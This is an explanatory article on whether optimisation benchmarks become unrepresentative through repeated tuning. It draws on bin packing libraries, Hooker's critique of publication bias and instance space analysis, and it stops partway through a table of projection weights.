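# Do optimisation benchmarks become unrepresentative through repeated tuning? Instance-space coverage as a test of benchmark adequacy

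## What is an optimisation benchmark, and what would make one unrepresentative?

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best of many permitted options, such as the shortest delivery route or the cheapest staff rota. Many algorithms exist for each such task, and mathematical analysis rarely shows which is best, because worst-case results describe pathological inputs and average-case results usually rest on very simple assumptions about the inputs. Most comparisons are therefore experiments. An optimisation benchmark is a shared, fixed collection of example problems for these experiments, on which anyone can run an algorithm and compare the outcome with published results.

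Researchers have used some of these collections since the 1990s and still have them at hand when they develop new algorithms. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, warned that ready-made libraries can lead researchers to put too much effort into performing well on the particular problems in them. If that continues for long enough, results on a collection might be little evidence of how algorithms perform on other problems. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which of several complaints is meant.

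### Problems, instances and solvers

The bin packing problem is to pack items of known weight into as few identical bins as possible without overloading any. Loading trucks, cutting steel bars to length and placing virtual machines on servers all have this form. An *instance* is one case of the problem, with a particular list of weights and bin capacity. Aydın (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing*, gives a small instance with items of weight 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 and bins of capacity 11. The weights add up to 21, so the items need at least two bins, and they fit in two with 9 and 2 in one and 5, 4 and 1 in the other.

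A *heuristic* is a procedure that finds a good solution quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. One simple heuristic, first fit, takes the items in turn and puts each into the first bin with room for it. If it takes the five items from lightest to heaviest, 1, 2 and 4 go into one bin, 5 goes into a second, and 9 goes into a third. First-fit decreasing first sorts the items from heaviest to lightest, and on this instance it needs only two bins, which is optimal.

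The usual measure is the *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a solution's objective value exceeds the lowest possible value. If a packing uses b bins and the optimum is opt, the gap is (b/opt − 1) × 100%. Using three bins where two would do gives a gap of 50%, while one extra bin on an instance that needs hundreds gives a gap of less than 1%.

An *exact solver* runs until it has proved that no better solution exists. Bin packing is NP-hard, which in practice means that the running time of general exact methods can grow explosively on some instances, so heuristics remain in use.

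### What a benchmark suite is for

A *benchmark suite* is a fixed, shared collection of instances on which researchers compare algorithms. The standard suite for bin packing is BPPLIB, a library of 6,195 instances (Delorme, Iori and Martello, 2018). Of these, 1,615 come from earlier papers and 3,840 from a random generator, which produced ten for each of 384 combinations of item count, bin capacity, and minimum and maximum item weight. The library also has 500 instances designed to be hard for exact solvers and 240 with very large capacities.

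*Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) lists sixteen scientific goals that a benchmark study may have. The most common is to compare algorithms. Running every algorithm on the same instances makes real differences between them easier to detect, since no algorithm can look good just because it was given easier ones.

A fixed suite also makes it possible to track progress. Delorme, Iori and Martello tested exact solvers of different ages on the same computer, with one minute per instance. They used the 976 literature instances that a textbook heuristic and a simple lower bound had not already settled. MTP (1990) solved 419, BISON (1997) solved 783 and BELOV (2006) solved 953, though some of BELOV's gain came from modern commercial software in its inner routines. With a few minutes per instance, BELOV could solve every instance then in common use. Those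 instances no longer separated the leading solvers, so they added the 500 hard ones. Being too easy is a different defect from being unrepresentative.

*Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts academic and industrial users of benchmarks. Academics benchmark to understand why algorithms behave as they do, while an industrial user often wants one reliable solver for one expensive problem and has little time for trials. Choosing a solver from benchmark results depends much more than academic study does on the suite resembling the problems outside it.

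Suites are of a few main kinds:

- Random generators are programs that produce as many instances as a researcher wants from chosen parameters, such as the number of items and their range of weights.
- Problem libraries, such as BPPLIB or the TSPLIB collection for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), gather instances of varied origin, many of them from earlier papers.
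- Competition sets are instances that the organisers of a contest choose in order to rank the entrants.
- Artificial functions, such as those in the BBOB suite for problems with continuous variables, are formulas that their designers wrote to pose particular, known difficulties.

These kinds overlap; BPPLIB, for example, includes a large random portion. Data from real operations would often be the best source, but Rardin and Uzsoy point out that firms are reluctant to release them and researchers can rarely get more than a few sets.

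### Three different faults

People who call a suite "unrepresentative" may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

They may mean that it has poor *coverage*, which is when its instances occupy only a small part of the space of possible instances, or occupy it very unevenly. To measure this, researchers describe each instance by *features*, numbers computed from the instance that capture its structure, such as the average weight of an item relative to the bin's capacity. Instance space analysis, a method for drawing maps of instances, starts from such features. Coverage depends on the suite and the space of possible instances, not on any particular user.

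They may mean that the suite lacks *representativeness*, which is how closely it matches the instances on which people intend to use the algorithms. The mix of those instances is the *target distribution*. Since users have different targets, the same suite can be representative for one and far from representative for another. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues likewise list "diverse" and "representative" as separate virtues of a problem set.

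People who call a benchmark unrepresentative may instead mean that researchers have fitted their methods to it. *Tuning* is any change to an algorithm's parameters, components or code that someone makes because it improves results on chosen instances. Tuning is normal and mostly useful. It becomes *method overfitting* when the improvement does not carry over to other instances. Strictly, the fault is in how the method relates to the benchmark, and the benchmark itself may be sound.

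Each fault can occur without the other two. BPPLIB contains two families of 100 bin packing instances, Schwerin 1 and Schwerin 2, whose items all weigh between 150 and 200 units and whose bins hold 1,000. A suite of only these 200 instances would have very poor coverage, since it leaves out almost every other kind of bin packing instance. It would still be close to ideal for a warehouse with the same range of item weights and the same bin capacity, at least if the warehouse's orders were also similar in size to the instances. An algorithm that nobody had adjusted on the 200 instances could not be overfitted to them.

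A new suite could also mislead the same warehouse, even if it covered every kind of bin packing instance evenly and nobody had had time to tune to it. Most of the average score would come from instances unlike any the warehouse will ever see. Kononova and colleagues describe a suite, BBOB, that has this problem by design. It includes a plain bowl-shaped function (the sphere) and a very elongated one (the ellipsoid) because comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows how it copes with elongation. For that purpose the elongation should be extreme, whether or not anything so extreme occurs in practice. As a result, an average over the whole suite doesn't estimate performance on any real class of problems. Kononova and colleagues also report that a current repository of test problems, suites and generators has 63 entries, of which 15 correspond to problems inspired by real applications.

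Overfitting can occur even when a benchmark is representative. Suppose that a carrier with very varied freight draws 50 instances at random from its own order book, so the sample is broad and matches the target. An engineer then tries a thousand parameter settings on these instances and keeps the best. Part of the winning setting's lead is real, but part is luck with those 50 lists of items and will not carry over to next month's orders. Rardin and Uzsoy recommend doing the early engineering on a few pilot instances, so that the rest can still be used for a fair test.

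Real cases are seldom so pure. The clearest recent one is BPPLIB's set of 500 hard instances, which has two classes called AI and ANI. An ANI instance starts from fifteen items whose total weight equals the capacity of three bins but which need four. Its makers then added triplets of items, each triplet filling one bin exactly, and chose the first item of each so that it could not fill a bin exactly with any of the items already there. They made each AI instance by splitting one of the original items of an ANI instance in two, which makes a perfect packing possible.

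Researchers applied general exact solvers to these classes for a decade, and the best solver solved 487 of the 500 instances within an hour each. In *Polynomial and Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Two Classes of Bin Packing Instances*, da Silva, de Lima and colleagues (2026) instead studied how the instances were constructed. Their ANI solver reverses the construction by finding and removing the triplets, which leaves the original fifteen items. Using one solver for each class, they solved all 500 instances, the slowest in 48 seconds. They also tried both solvers on 5,040 other BPPLIB instances, but only 13 met the solvers' entry conditions, and the solvers solved none of them.

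If a table showed only the AI and ANI classes, these two solvers would look like the best bin packing algorithms in existence. Da Silva and colleagues present them as specific to those classes and useful elsewhere only as a quick first check, and conclude that the field needs new hard instances. The case shows that overfitting can happen at different levels. These solvers are fitted to the recipe that generates the instances rather than to 500 particular lists of numbers, so they should work just as well on a fresh instance from the same recipe.

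*Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives a milder example from online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time. Heuristics that a language model evolved on instances with one distribution of item sizes appeared to generalise to other instances from that distribution, but not to other distributions. Testing such a heuristic only on new instances from the training distribution would not reveal this weakness.

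Coverage, representativeness and overfitting need to be distinguished because each requires different evidence. Instance features are enough to judge coverage. Judging representativeness requires some knowledge of the target, which is often the hardest thing to get. Testing for overfitting requires running the tuned method on instances that were not used in the tuning.

### How the mix decides the winner

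An invented example shows that the mix of instances in a suite can by itself decide which heuristic wins. A suite has 100 instances, 80 of kind P and 20 of kind Q. Heuristic A has an optimality gap of 1% on P and 9% on Q. Heuristic B has a gap of 3% on both. On the suite, A averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6% and B averages 3%, so A wins. For a user who meets P and Q equally often, A averages 5% and B still averages 3%, so B wins.

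| Share of Q in the mix | Mean gap of A | Mean gap of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the suite) | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

If q is the share of Q, A's average is 1 + 8q per cent, which equals B's at q = 0.25. The ranking flips at that point, and the suite's share of Q is only five percentage points away from it. Nobody has tuned anything here, and the suite contains both kinds of instance. The suite's ranking is correct for a user whose real mix is 80 to 20.

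Most of the damage comes from reporting only the averages, 2.6% against 3.0%. Readers need the four separate gaps to reweight the results for another mix, or to see that using A on P and B on Q beats either heuristic alone, averaging 1.4% on the suite and 2% on the even mix.

Aydın's results on the 1,615 literature instances of BPPLIB show the same pattern. First-fit decreasing has a mean gap of 2.66% over the whole set, but its gap by family ranges from 0.47% on Scholl 1 (720 instances) to 14.69% on Falkenauer T (80 instances, whose items fill the bins exactly in threes). Weighting the nine families equally raises the mean to about 4.75%, with no change to the heuristic or the runs.

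Aydın's own method, a neural network that learns which partly filled bins to merge, lowers the mean gap to 2.31%. Its biggest gain is on Falkenauer T, where the gap falls to 11.88%, while on Scholl 1 it is slightly worse than first-fit decreasing (0.51%). First-fit decreasing also solves more instances to optimality (795 against 729), largely because easy Scholl 1 instances make up almost half the set. It is therefore the better choice for someone whose orders look like Scholl 1.

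### What No Free Lunch does and does not settle

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered algorithms that learn about a problem only by evaluating candidate solutions, and counted only evaluations of new candidates. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible cost function on a fixed, finite set of candidates. They concluded that one should be very wary of generalising from results on a few sample problems, and that an algorithm has to match the problems it will meet. This is a good reason to name the set of instances behind any claim of superiority, but it does not help in choosing that set, or imply that a lead on one suite must become a deficit on another. Most of the functions in the average assign costs without any pattern, unlike real problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch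 Theorems for Optimization*, start from a sharper version, in which equality holds if and only if all the functions in the set are equally likely and every reshuffling of a function's costs among the candidates gives another function in the set. Problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet that condition. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, collects misreadings of the theorems, two of which bear directly on benchmarks. Some researchers have cited the theorems to explain why a lead on synthetic problems vanished on real ones, although the real problems had different sizes and hence different sets of candidates, to which the theorems do not jointly apply. Others have taken a table with different winners on different instances as proof of the theorems, although the theorems do not constrain results on so few instances.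 The theorems do not rule out a single algorithm being the best on every problem that anyone cares about, and only experiments on well-chosen instances can show whether one is.

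## How could repeated tuning narrow a benchmark suite?

Most researchers take their test instances from earlier papers. John Hooker, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Testing Heuristics* (1995) that this habit biases both the instances and the algorithms. He compared most experimental studies of heuristics to track meets, in which a researcher tests a new algorithm against known ones on a standard set of problems, publishes if it wins and abandons it if it loses. His concern is that this routine can bias a benchmark suite even when every researcher is honest.

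### Hooker's argument

An instance is usually first published in a paper that presents a new algorithm. The paper would probably not exist if the algorithm had done badly on most of its instances. Instances that some existing algorithm handles well are therefore more likely to enter the literature and the libraries that people compile from it. This can be called instance selection.

Once researchers accept a set of instances as standard, they test new methods on it. A new method that does well where older methods do badly then looks poor, because the standard set has few instances of that kind. Its inventor may decide that it has failed and never submit it, and a journal is less likely to accept it if it is submitted. This second step, algorithm selection, leaves the field with methods that excel on instances that earlier methods helped to pick.

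Hooker raised tuning separately, as a problem of fair comparison, but tuning strengthens both steps. A developer can usually adjust an algorithm's parameters to do better on a given set. Hooker pointed out that asking everyone for an untuned "vanilla" version doesn't help, because someone has to choose the vanilla settings, and nobody will deliberately choose ones that do badly on the currently accepted benchmark.

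Tuning can't change which instances are in a fixed suite, so if it narrows suites at all, it does so indirectly, by producing more specialised algorithms that influence what later papers add. It also matters whether tuning for one kind of instance makes an algorithm worse on others. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues report the view that it may, though not for every pair of instance groups, since two groups may be related so that an improvement on one carries over to the other.

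Early results against polished competitors can also decide whether anyone develops an idea further. Hooker cites a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that people might have judged interior point methods, a family of algorithms for linear programming, too unpromising to pursue if the methods had appeared a couple of years later, after the rival simplex codes had improved rapidly.

Hooker offered no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism he described is plausible given how people publish. He also doubted that the field could recognise a representative set of problems if it had one, because many real problems are proprietary and new ones keep appearing.

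### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that two kinds of instance, P and Q, are equally common in the world. Current algorithms do well on P and struggle with Q, so a P instance has a 0.9 probability of getting into the literature and a Q instance has a 0.3 probability. Out of 100 instances of each kind, 90 of P and 30 of Q get in on average. The resulting suite is 75% P, although the real mix is even. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the mix, so 0.09 and 0.03 would give the same one.

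In the earlier example of two invented heuristics, instance selection hides B's lead over A. Heuristic A has an optimality gap of 1% on P and 9% on Q, while B has 3% on both. They tie on this suite, where Q makes up 25% of the instances, but B is two percentage points better on the real mix, which is half P and half Q. B's inventor sees only a tie with an established method and has little to publish.

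If researchers keep adding instances with the same probabilities, the suite stays at 75% P. It becomes steadily narrower only if tuning on the suite shifts those probabilities further towards P. If, after years of tuning, the leading methods are better on P and worse on Q, and the probabilities for P and Q instances become 0.95 and 0.1, the next batch will be about 90% P. A suite therefore gets narrower with use only if tuning makes methods worse on Q, or at least widens the difference between their performance on P and Q. The publication habit alone is enough for a suite to start out biased and stay that way.

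Real data show how much the choice of instances can favour one family of solvers. Gschwind and Irnich proposed the 240 most recent instances in BPPLIB to test an improvement to column generation, which solves a very large linear programme by adding possible packings only as they become useful. Delorme and colleagues gave three solvers an hour for each instance. BELOV, which relies on column generation, solved all 240, in 6.8 seconds on average. VPSOLVER and ARCFLOW, which use a formulation that grows with the capacity of the bins, solved 113 and 39. But on Falkenauer T, an older class whose items fill the bins exactly in threes, VPSOLVER solved all 80 instances within a minute each and BELOV solved only 57.

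Someone who knew only one of these two sets would draw the wrong conclusion about one of the solvers. Gschwind and Irnich had good reason to choose instances suited to studying column generation, which was their subject. The problem arises when other people reuse those instances as if they were a neutral sample.

### The dispute over five bin packing instances

Soon after Hooker's paper, two researchers argued about a concrete case in the same journal, the *Journal of Heuristics*. In 1996 Emanuel Falkenauer had published a genetic algorithm for bin packing, which improves a population of candidate packings by combining and altering them. He tested it on two classes of 80 instances each. One was Falkenauer T and the other, Falkenauer U, has items with weights spread uniformly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. Five instances remained open, which means that nobody had proved what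 the optimum was, and there was a conjecture for each that the best reported packing was optimal. (They must have been of the uniform kind, as the triplet instances have a known optimum by construction.)

Gent (1997), in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, settled all five, either by hand or with very simple heuristics. He disproved the conjecture in four cases by finding a better packing, and proved it in the fifth. Some of this work led to programs that found better solutions than Falkenauer had reported, up to 10,000 times faster. He concluded that the five instances were easy and that future experimenters should take care to use benchmark problems they can reasonably regard as hard.

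Falkenauer (1998) replied in *On Method Overfitting*. He agreed that benchmark problems should be hard, but thought it "truer still" that methods should be useful for more than beating one particular benchmark. He argued that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily lead to publications that contribute little to solving practical problems. His criticism implies that someone who works through five instances by hand may learn little about bin packing beyond those five.

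In *A Response to "On Method Overfitting"*, Gent (1999) argued that if special-purpose methods can be overfitted to benchmarks, so can general ones. He cites a machine learning paper by Holte (1993), who reported that very simple classification rules do well on most commonly used datasets.

Gent and Falkenauer were mostly making different claims, and both can be right. Gent originally complained that the instances were too easy to show that a sophisticated method was worth having, while Falkenauer was concerned with what methods are good for outside the benchmark. Gent's second point is also right, and it matters more for long-lived suites. A genetic algorithm can run on any bin packing instance, but its developer still has to choose a population size, mutation rates and rules for combining solutions, and may choose all of them by looking at results on the same 160 instances. This kind of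 overfitting is harder to spot than a solver that accepts only one type of input.

None of this shows that either man's method was overfitted. Finding out would require running Gent's heuristics and Falkenauer's algorithm on instances that neither of them had used, because a speed-up on the original instances can't show how the methods perform on others.

*Solution of Bin Packing Instances in Falkenauer T Class* (2025) presents an algorithm that solves all 80 Falkenauer T instances in a total of 1.18 seconds with backtracking, or 2.39 seconds with local search. It needs no genetic algorithm or similar method. Many researchers had continued to regard these instances as hard, and first-fit decreasing did badly on them in Aydın's tests.

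Requiring exactly three items in every bin greatly narrows the search. In the first of the smallest instances, which has 60 items and 20 bins of capacity 1,000, no two of the 19 largest items can share a bin, because even the two smallest of them (382 and 376) and the lightest item in the instance (251) total 1,009. The algorithm can therefore put each of the 19 in its own bin before it searches. Only six items could be the largest in the last bin.

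The result supports Gent's view that people call instances hard too readily. It also fits Falkenauer's complaint, because the algorithm works only where one can list the acceptable triplets in advance. The same is true of da Silva and colleagues' solvers for the AI and ANI classes.

### Drift towards hardness

Gent's demand for hard benchmarks suggests a tendency that works against instance selection, because researchers lose interest in instances that every algorithm solves and look for ones that none can. Smith-Miles and Muñoz observe in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* that a map of instances often shows a benchmark moving over time, typically towards harder instances, as better algorithms and faster computers make old challenges easy.

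Researchers on bin packing have added harder instances as solvers have improved. By 2018 BELOV needed a negligible fraction of a second for each of the Falkenauer U instances on which Delorme and colleagues tested it, while the branch-and-bound code BISON, from 1997, solved only 44 of the 74 within a minute. Wäscher and Gau had meanwhile contributed 17 very hard instances picked from a much larger collection. The AI and ANI classes went further by targeting a specific weakness in leading exact solvers, which compute a lower bound on the number of bins from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of packings. On an ANI instance, an optimal packing is easy to find, but the bound is lower than the number of bins it uses, so the solver struggles to prove that the packing is optimal. On an AI instance, the bound equals the optimal number of bins, but a packing that attains it is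 hard to find. Researchers on the knapsack problem have likewise designed new classes after solvers caught up with the old ones.

Selecting for hardness can change a suite's mix of instances. Suppose, using the invented numbers from above, that current algorithms solve an instance of kind P with probability 0.9 and one of kind Q with probability 0.3, and that a library's makers keep only the unsolved instances. Out of 100 of each kind, on average 10 of P and 70 of Q remain, so Q's share of the suite rises from 50% to 87.5%.

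| Rule for keeping instances | Share of Q | Mean gap of A | Mean gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all (the real mix) | 50% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Keep those current algorithms solve | 25% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Keep those current algorithms fail to solve | 87.5% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Selecting for hardness overcorrects the original bias, so the suite now exaggerates B's advantage. The selection puts the algorithms used to screen the instances at a disadvantage and favours any new algorithm that works differently. A lead on a deliberately hard suite therefore does not imply a lead in general. The instances are hard for the algorithms of the day, as the later history of Falkenauer T and the ANI class shows.

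Real suites don't follow either rule cleanly. The most publishable instance is one that older algorithms fail on and the new one solves, so choosing it mixes the two kinds of selection. Most libraries also grow in layers, with early instances that old methods could solve and later ones that people added to defeat those methods. Such a collection might cover the possible instances better than any of its layers, or it might have two dense clumps with little between them, and we can't determine which by argument.

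Making a benchmark harder by using larger instances also has drawbacks. Wheeler Ruml, of the University of New Hampshire, argues that testing on small instances is better than solving the largest possible ones. Small instances make replication easier and allow a more diverse set, and he thinks large benchmarks support few conclusions that small ones can't.

### Why keep common benchmarks?

Hooker thought benchmarks were suitable for comparing finished products, but wanted researchers to do their science with controlled experiments. The experimenter generates instances that differ in one chosen respect, such as size or density, and sees how performance changes. The instances may be deliberately unrealistic. Parameter settings become another thing to vary, so researchers no longer have to decide how much tuning is fair. This is good advice for finding out why an algorithm works, but it doesn't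 tell a user which solver to buy, and a field still needs a fixed point of comparison to know whether its solvers are improving.

Shared instances also help to catch mistakes. Gent, Grant and colleagues (1997) describe one of their own in *How Not To Do It*, which they noticed a few days before submitting a paper because their data were inconsistent with results that others had published. Their instance generator was supposed to put 3 conflicts out of a possible 9 into each constraint, but a rounding error made it calculate 9 × (3/9) as 2.999…, which it truncated to 2. Every line of their result files recorded the true conflict density, 0.222, but they had not looked at the raw data.

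*Problems with Benchmarks*, a lecture slide on Gent's university website, lists two advantages of randomly generated instances: an unlimited supply of tests and no chance to "cheat" by hardwiring an algorithm to particular instances. But generators can be defective. In a 2025 talk, Gent recalled that more than 40 papers over five years had relied on a flawed generator for constraint satisfaction problems, in which one must give values to variables without breaking any rule. For each constraint, the generator forbade a fixed number of pairs of values at random. If that number was large enough, the forbidden pairs could rule out one value of a variable completely. As instances grow, it becomes almost certain that some variable will lose all its values in this way, which makes the instance trivially unsolvable. The flaw affected few of the experiments at the sizes people had used.

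Another reason is that the alternative may be worse, because without a standard set each author can pick their own instances without restraint. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Optimization Heuristics*, a report by Auger, Bosman and colleagues on a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, authors often cherry-pick problems, running times and competitors to make their own algorithm look good. One of the seminar's working groups therefore recommended that anyone who uses only part of a standard collection should explain why, and that researchers should tune the older algorithms in a comparison on the same instances and with the same effort as the new one.

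Experienced people at the same seminar still shared Hooker's worries, though they offered opinions rather than measurements. Some participants warned of the risk of using benchmarks "overfitted by so many people". Tea Tušar, of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, said that how to build a suite that resists overfitting is a very important open question. The working group also noted that competitions can be extremely motivating and drive relevant progress but rarely bring out contributions in relevant niches, which is close to what Hooker said about complementary methods.

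Shared benchmarks make some differences between fields visible. *PackLib2* (2007), an article on a library for packing problems in several dimensions, contrasts progress on these problems with progress on the travelling salesman problem. The size of solved travelling salesman benchmark instances had grown by several orders of magnitude, up to a tour of 24,978 Swedish cities, while multi-dimensional packing had seen no such breakthrough. We can be fairly confident of a contrast that large even if both sets of instances are somewhat biased, but less confident of a lead of half a percentage point between two heuristics.

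### What the argument predicts

Hooker makes claims about things nobody recorded, such as which methods people abandoned, but those claims have consequences that we can check now.

If instance selection is real, instances mapped by their features should cluster by source and date, and each cluster should lie where the algorithm from its own paper does well. Clusters alone are weak evidence, because a generator with a narrow range of parameters will produce one whatever its author's motives. A better test is to run algorithms from several periods on each batch of instances and plot the results on a dated map. This could distinguish instance selection from drift towards hardness, because selection should keep new batches close to regions that the methods of their time could already handle, while drift should move them away.

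If method overfitting has occurred, an algorithm that its developers adjusted on a suite should have a smaller lead over an older competitor on instances that played no part in the development. A smaller lead on fresh instances from the same generator suggests that part of the original lead was luck, while on instances from a different source it may also mean that the method has become specialised. The measure has to be the lead over a competitor on the same instances, because every algorithm's gap will rise if the new instances are harder. A lead that persists would count against overfitting, however long people had been using the suite. Researchers have run transfer experiments of this kind for several problems.

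Rankings should also change outside the suite, with methods that look mediocre on the standard instances winning in regions where the suite has few instances. This is good evidence of poor coverage but weak evidence of tuning, since a change in the mix of instances can reverse a ranking when nobody has tuned anything. A better test of tuning would compare algorithms from before and after the suite became standard. If performance drops more outside the suite for the later algorithms than for the earlier ones, relative to their results on it, then development on the suite is a likely cause, although the later algorithms may differ in other ways too.

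Algorithm selection is the hardest part to test, because methods that nobody published left no results. A partial check is to run old or unfashionable methods on the kinds of instance that a suite lacks and see how often they win. There would be a better record if journals had followed Hooker's proposal to publish studies of algorithms that fail miserably, provided the failure teaches something.

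## How does instance space analysis turn a suite into a map?

Some checks on Hooker's argument need a map that shows where each batch of instances lies and where each algorithm does well. Instance space analysis (ISA) draws such maps. Kate Smith-Miles and her co-workers at the University of Melbourne developed it over about a decade, and Smith-Miles, Muñoz and Neelofar (2020) trace it to three papers on graph colouring from 2012 to 2015.

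### Rice's framework and what ISA adds

ISA extends a framework that John Rice set out in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a technical report that became a journal article in 1976. Rice wanted to choose the algorithm that will do best on a given instance. His framework has four sets: the problem space contains every instance that could come up, the algorithm space contains the available algorithms, the feature space contains the lists of numbers that describe instances, and the performance space contains results such as cost or running time. A *selection mapping* is a rule for choosing an algorithm from an instance's features, such as "use A on kind P and B on kind Q" in the invented example with heuristics A and B.

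According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search*, Guo showed in 2003 that the general algorithm selection problem is undecidable, so no procedure can solve it in every case. In practice, people learn a selection rule from experiments on a sample of instances, and a poor sample will probably produce a poor rule.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz distinguish the problem space from the part of it on which someone has actually run the algorithms, such as a benchmark suite. Rice's framework uses the results on that part to learn a mapping that selects an algorithm for each instance. ISA also uses these data to place each instance on a plane, estimate the outline within which all possible instances should lie, and mark the regions where each algorithm does well. One can then ask how much of the outline the suite fills.

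Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe the method as a loop. Researchers collect features and results, build the map, predict performance across it, mark the regions, study the map, and then add instances, algorithms or features where it is inadequate. They stop when the instances fill the outline without gaps and no newly proposed features are worth adding to the projection.

### The timetabling data

Smith-Miles and Muñoz use university course timetabling as their worked example, which means giving lectures times and rooms with as few conflicts as possible. Track 3 of the 2007 International Timetabling Competition used 21 real instances from the University of Udine in Italy, and they took two of the best algorithms from that competition. SACP relies on simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse timetable to escape a dead end, but does so less often as it runs. TSCS relies on tabu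 search, which keeps moving to nearby timetables but cannot undo its recent moves.

Since 21 instances are too few to map, the researchers added 4,492 from a random generator by Burke and colleagues. They then used machine learning to adjust the generator's parameters so that its instances resembled real ones and separated the two algorithms better, and added 3,686 of these "real-world-like" instances.

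| Source | SACP better | TSCS better | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 | 4,492 |
| Real-world-like | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 | 3,686 |
| Udine | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 2,096 | 2,409 | 3,694 | 8,199 |

A conventional analysis would end here, with the algorithms about equal and TSCS slightly ahead (better on 29% of instances, worse on 26% and tied on 45%).

### Labelling and rescaling

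The software first labels every result "good" or "not good", using a definition that the user supplies. The definition can be absolute, such as fewer than 50 conflicts, or relative to the best algorithm on the same instance. For a cost that should be low, the relative rule labels a result good if

(cost ÷ best cost) − 1 ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Suppose that SACP leaves 12 conflicts and TSCS leaves 10. SACP's figure is 12/10 − 1 = 0.2, so with ε = 0.25 both are good, and with ε = 0 only TSCS is. The timetabling case uses ε = 0, so "good" means best or tied for best. An algorithm that loses by one conflict in a thousand gets the same label as one that loses by half. Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition "somewhat arbitrary" and warn that it has a significant influence on the results.

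Next comes rescaling, because the later steps add up quantities in different units, such as seats and courses. It has three parts:

- The software limits outliers by moving any value further than five interquartile ranges from the feature's median back to that limit. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data.)
- It shifts each feature so that its smallest value is positive and applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces a value f by (f^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln f if λ = 0. The software picks the λ that makes the values look most like a bell curve. With λ = 1 the shape of the data stays as it was, while λ = 0 pulls in a long tail of large values.
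- It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so every feature ends up with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Performance values go through the same Box-Cox and standardising steps.

### Choosing the features

Researchers have to propose the features, which takes knowledge of the problem. For timetabling there were 32. Three describe size (courses, lectures and rooms), and six describe the rooms and class sizes. Another 21 come from graphs in which each course is a point and a line joins two courses that cannot take place at the same time. Scheduling those courses is a form of graph colouring, with time periods as the colours, so the remaining two features come from running DSATUR, a quick colouring heuristic, on the instance.

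The software then shortens the list of features. It computes the correlation between each feature and each algorithm's performance, treating statistically insignificant correlations as zero. It keeps the most strongly correlated feature for each algorithm, plus any feature with an absolute correlation of at least 0.3 with any algorithm's performance.

Many of the surviving features will measure nearly the same thing. To remove the duplicates, the software groups the features with k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting items into a chosen number of groups. The distance between two features is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their correlation, so perfectly correlated features are at distance 0 whether the correlation is positive or negative. The software then uses one feature from each group.

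To choose one feature from each group, the software tries out combinations. For each combination, it makes a rough two-dimensional map and trains random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees) to predict from the map position whether each algorithm is good. It keeps the combination with the lowest average error. If all 32 timetabling features had been kept and had fallen into seven groups of four or five, there would be 4³ × 5⁴ = 40,000 combinations. According to PyPI's *Instance Space Analysis* page, the software tests every combination only when there are fewer than 1,000 and otherwise searches with a genetic algorithm. The same page advises against using more than ten features in the next step.

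Seven features remained for timetabling. This stage would have removed any feature that matters in practice but has little effect on these two algorithms, so how different two instances appear on the map depends on the algorithm portfolio.

### The projection

Seven features would need a seven-dimensional picture, so the next step compresses them to two coordinates. Let F be the table of rescaled features, with a row for each feature and a column for each instance, and let Y be the corresponding table of performance. For timetabling, F has 7 rows, Y has 2, and both have 8,199 columns. A projection is a matrix A with 2 rows and 7 columns, and

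Z = AF

gives the two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, of every instance.

There are endless ways to compress seven numbers into two. Smith-Miles and Muñoz choose among them by how much of the data one could recover from the map alone, using only linear formulas. A matrix B estimates the features from the coordinates, and a matrix C estimates the performance. The software looks for the A, B and C that minimise

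‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The F term is the error in recovering the features, and the Y term is the error in recovering performance. When the total is small, features and performance tend to rise steadily from one side of the map to the other, which makes it possible to read off, for example, that instances get larger towards the left.

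This differs from principal component analysis, the usual way to compress a table of numbers, which would try to preserve the variation in F and ignore performance. The difference matters more when the portfolio is larger. Every row of F and Y has the same variance after rescaling, so in the timetabling case, features account for seven of the nine rows whose variation the map has to reproduce, and performance for only two.

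Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2017) introduced this projection in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* and proved that a best solution exists. It is not unique, because the map can be stretched or rotated without changing the error if B and C are adjusted to match. The software therefore runs a numerical optimiser from 30 random starting points and keeps the solution in which the distances between instances on the map correlate best with their distances in the full feature space.

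For timetabling, the published matrix has these weights:

| Feature | What it measures | Weight in z₁ | Weight in z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sum | Sum of the colour numbers that DSATUR gives the courses | −0.9785 | 0.3046 |
| Teacher conflicts | Mean number of courses that clash with a course because of its teachers | 0.8996 | −0.2604 |
| Room options | Mean number of rooms that suit a course | 0.7188 | 1.1367 |
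| Courses | Number of courses | −0.0952 | 0.5218 |
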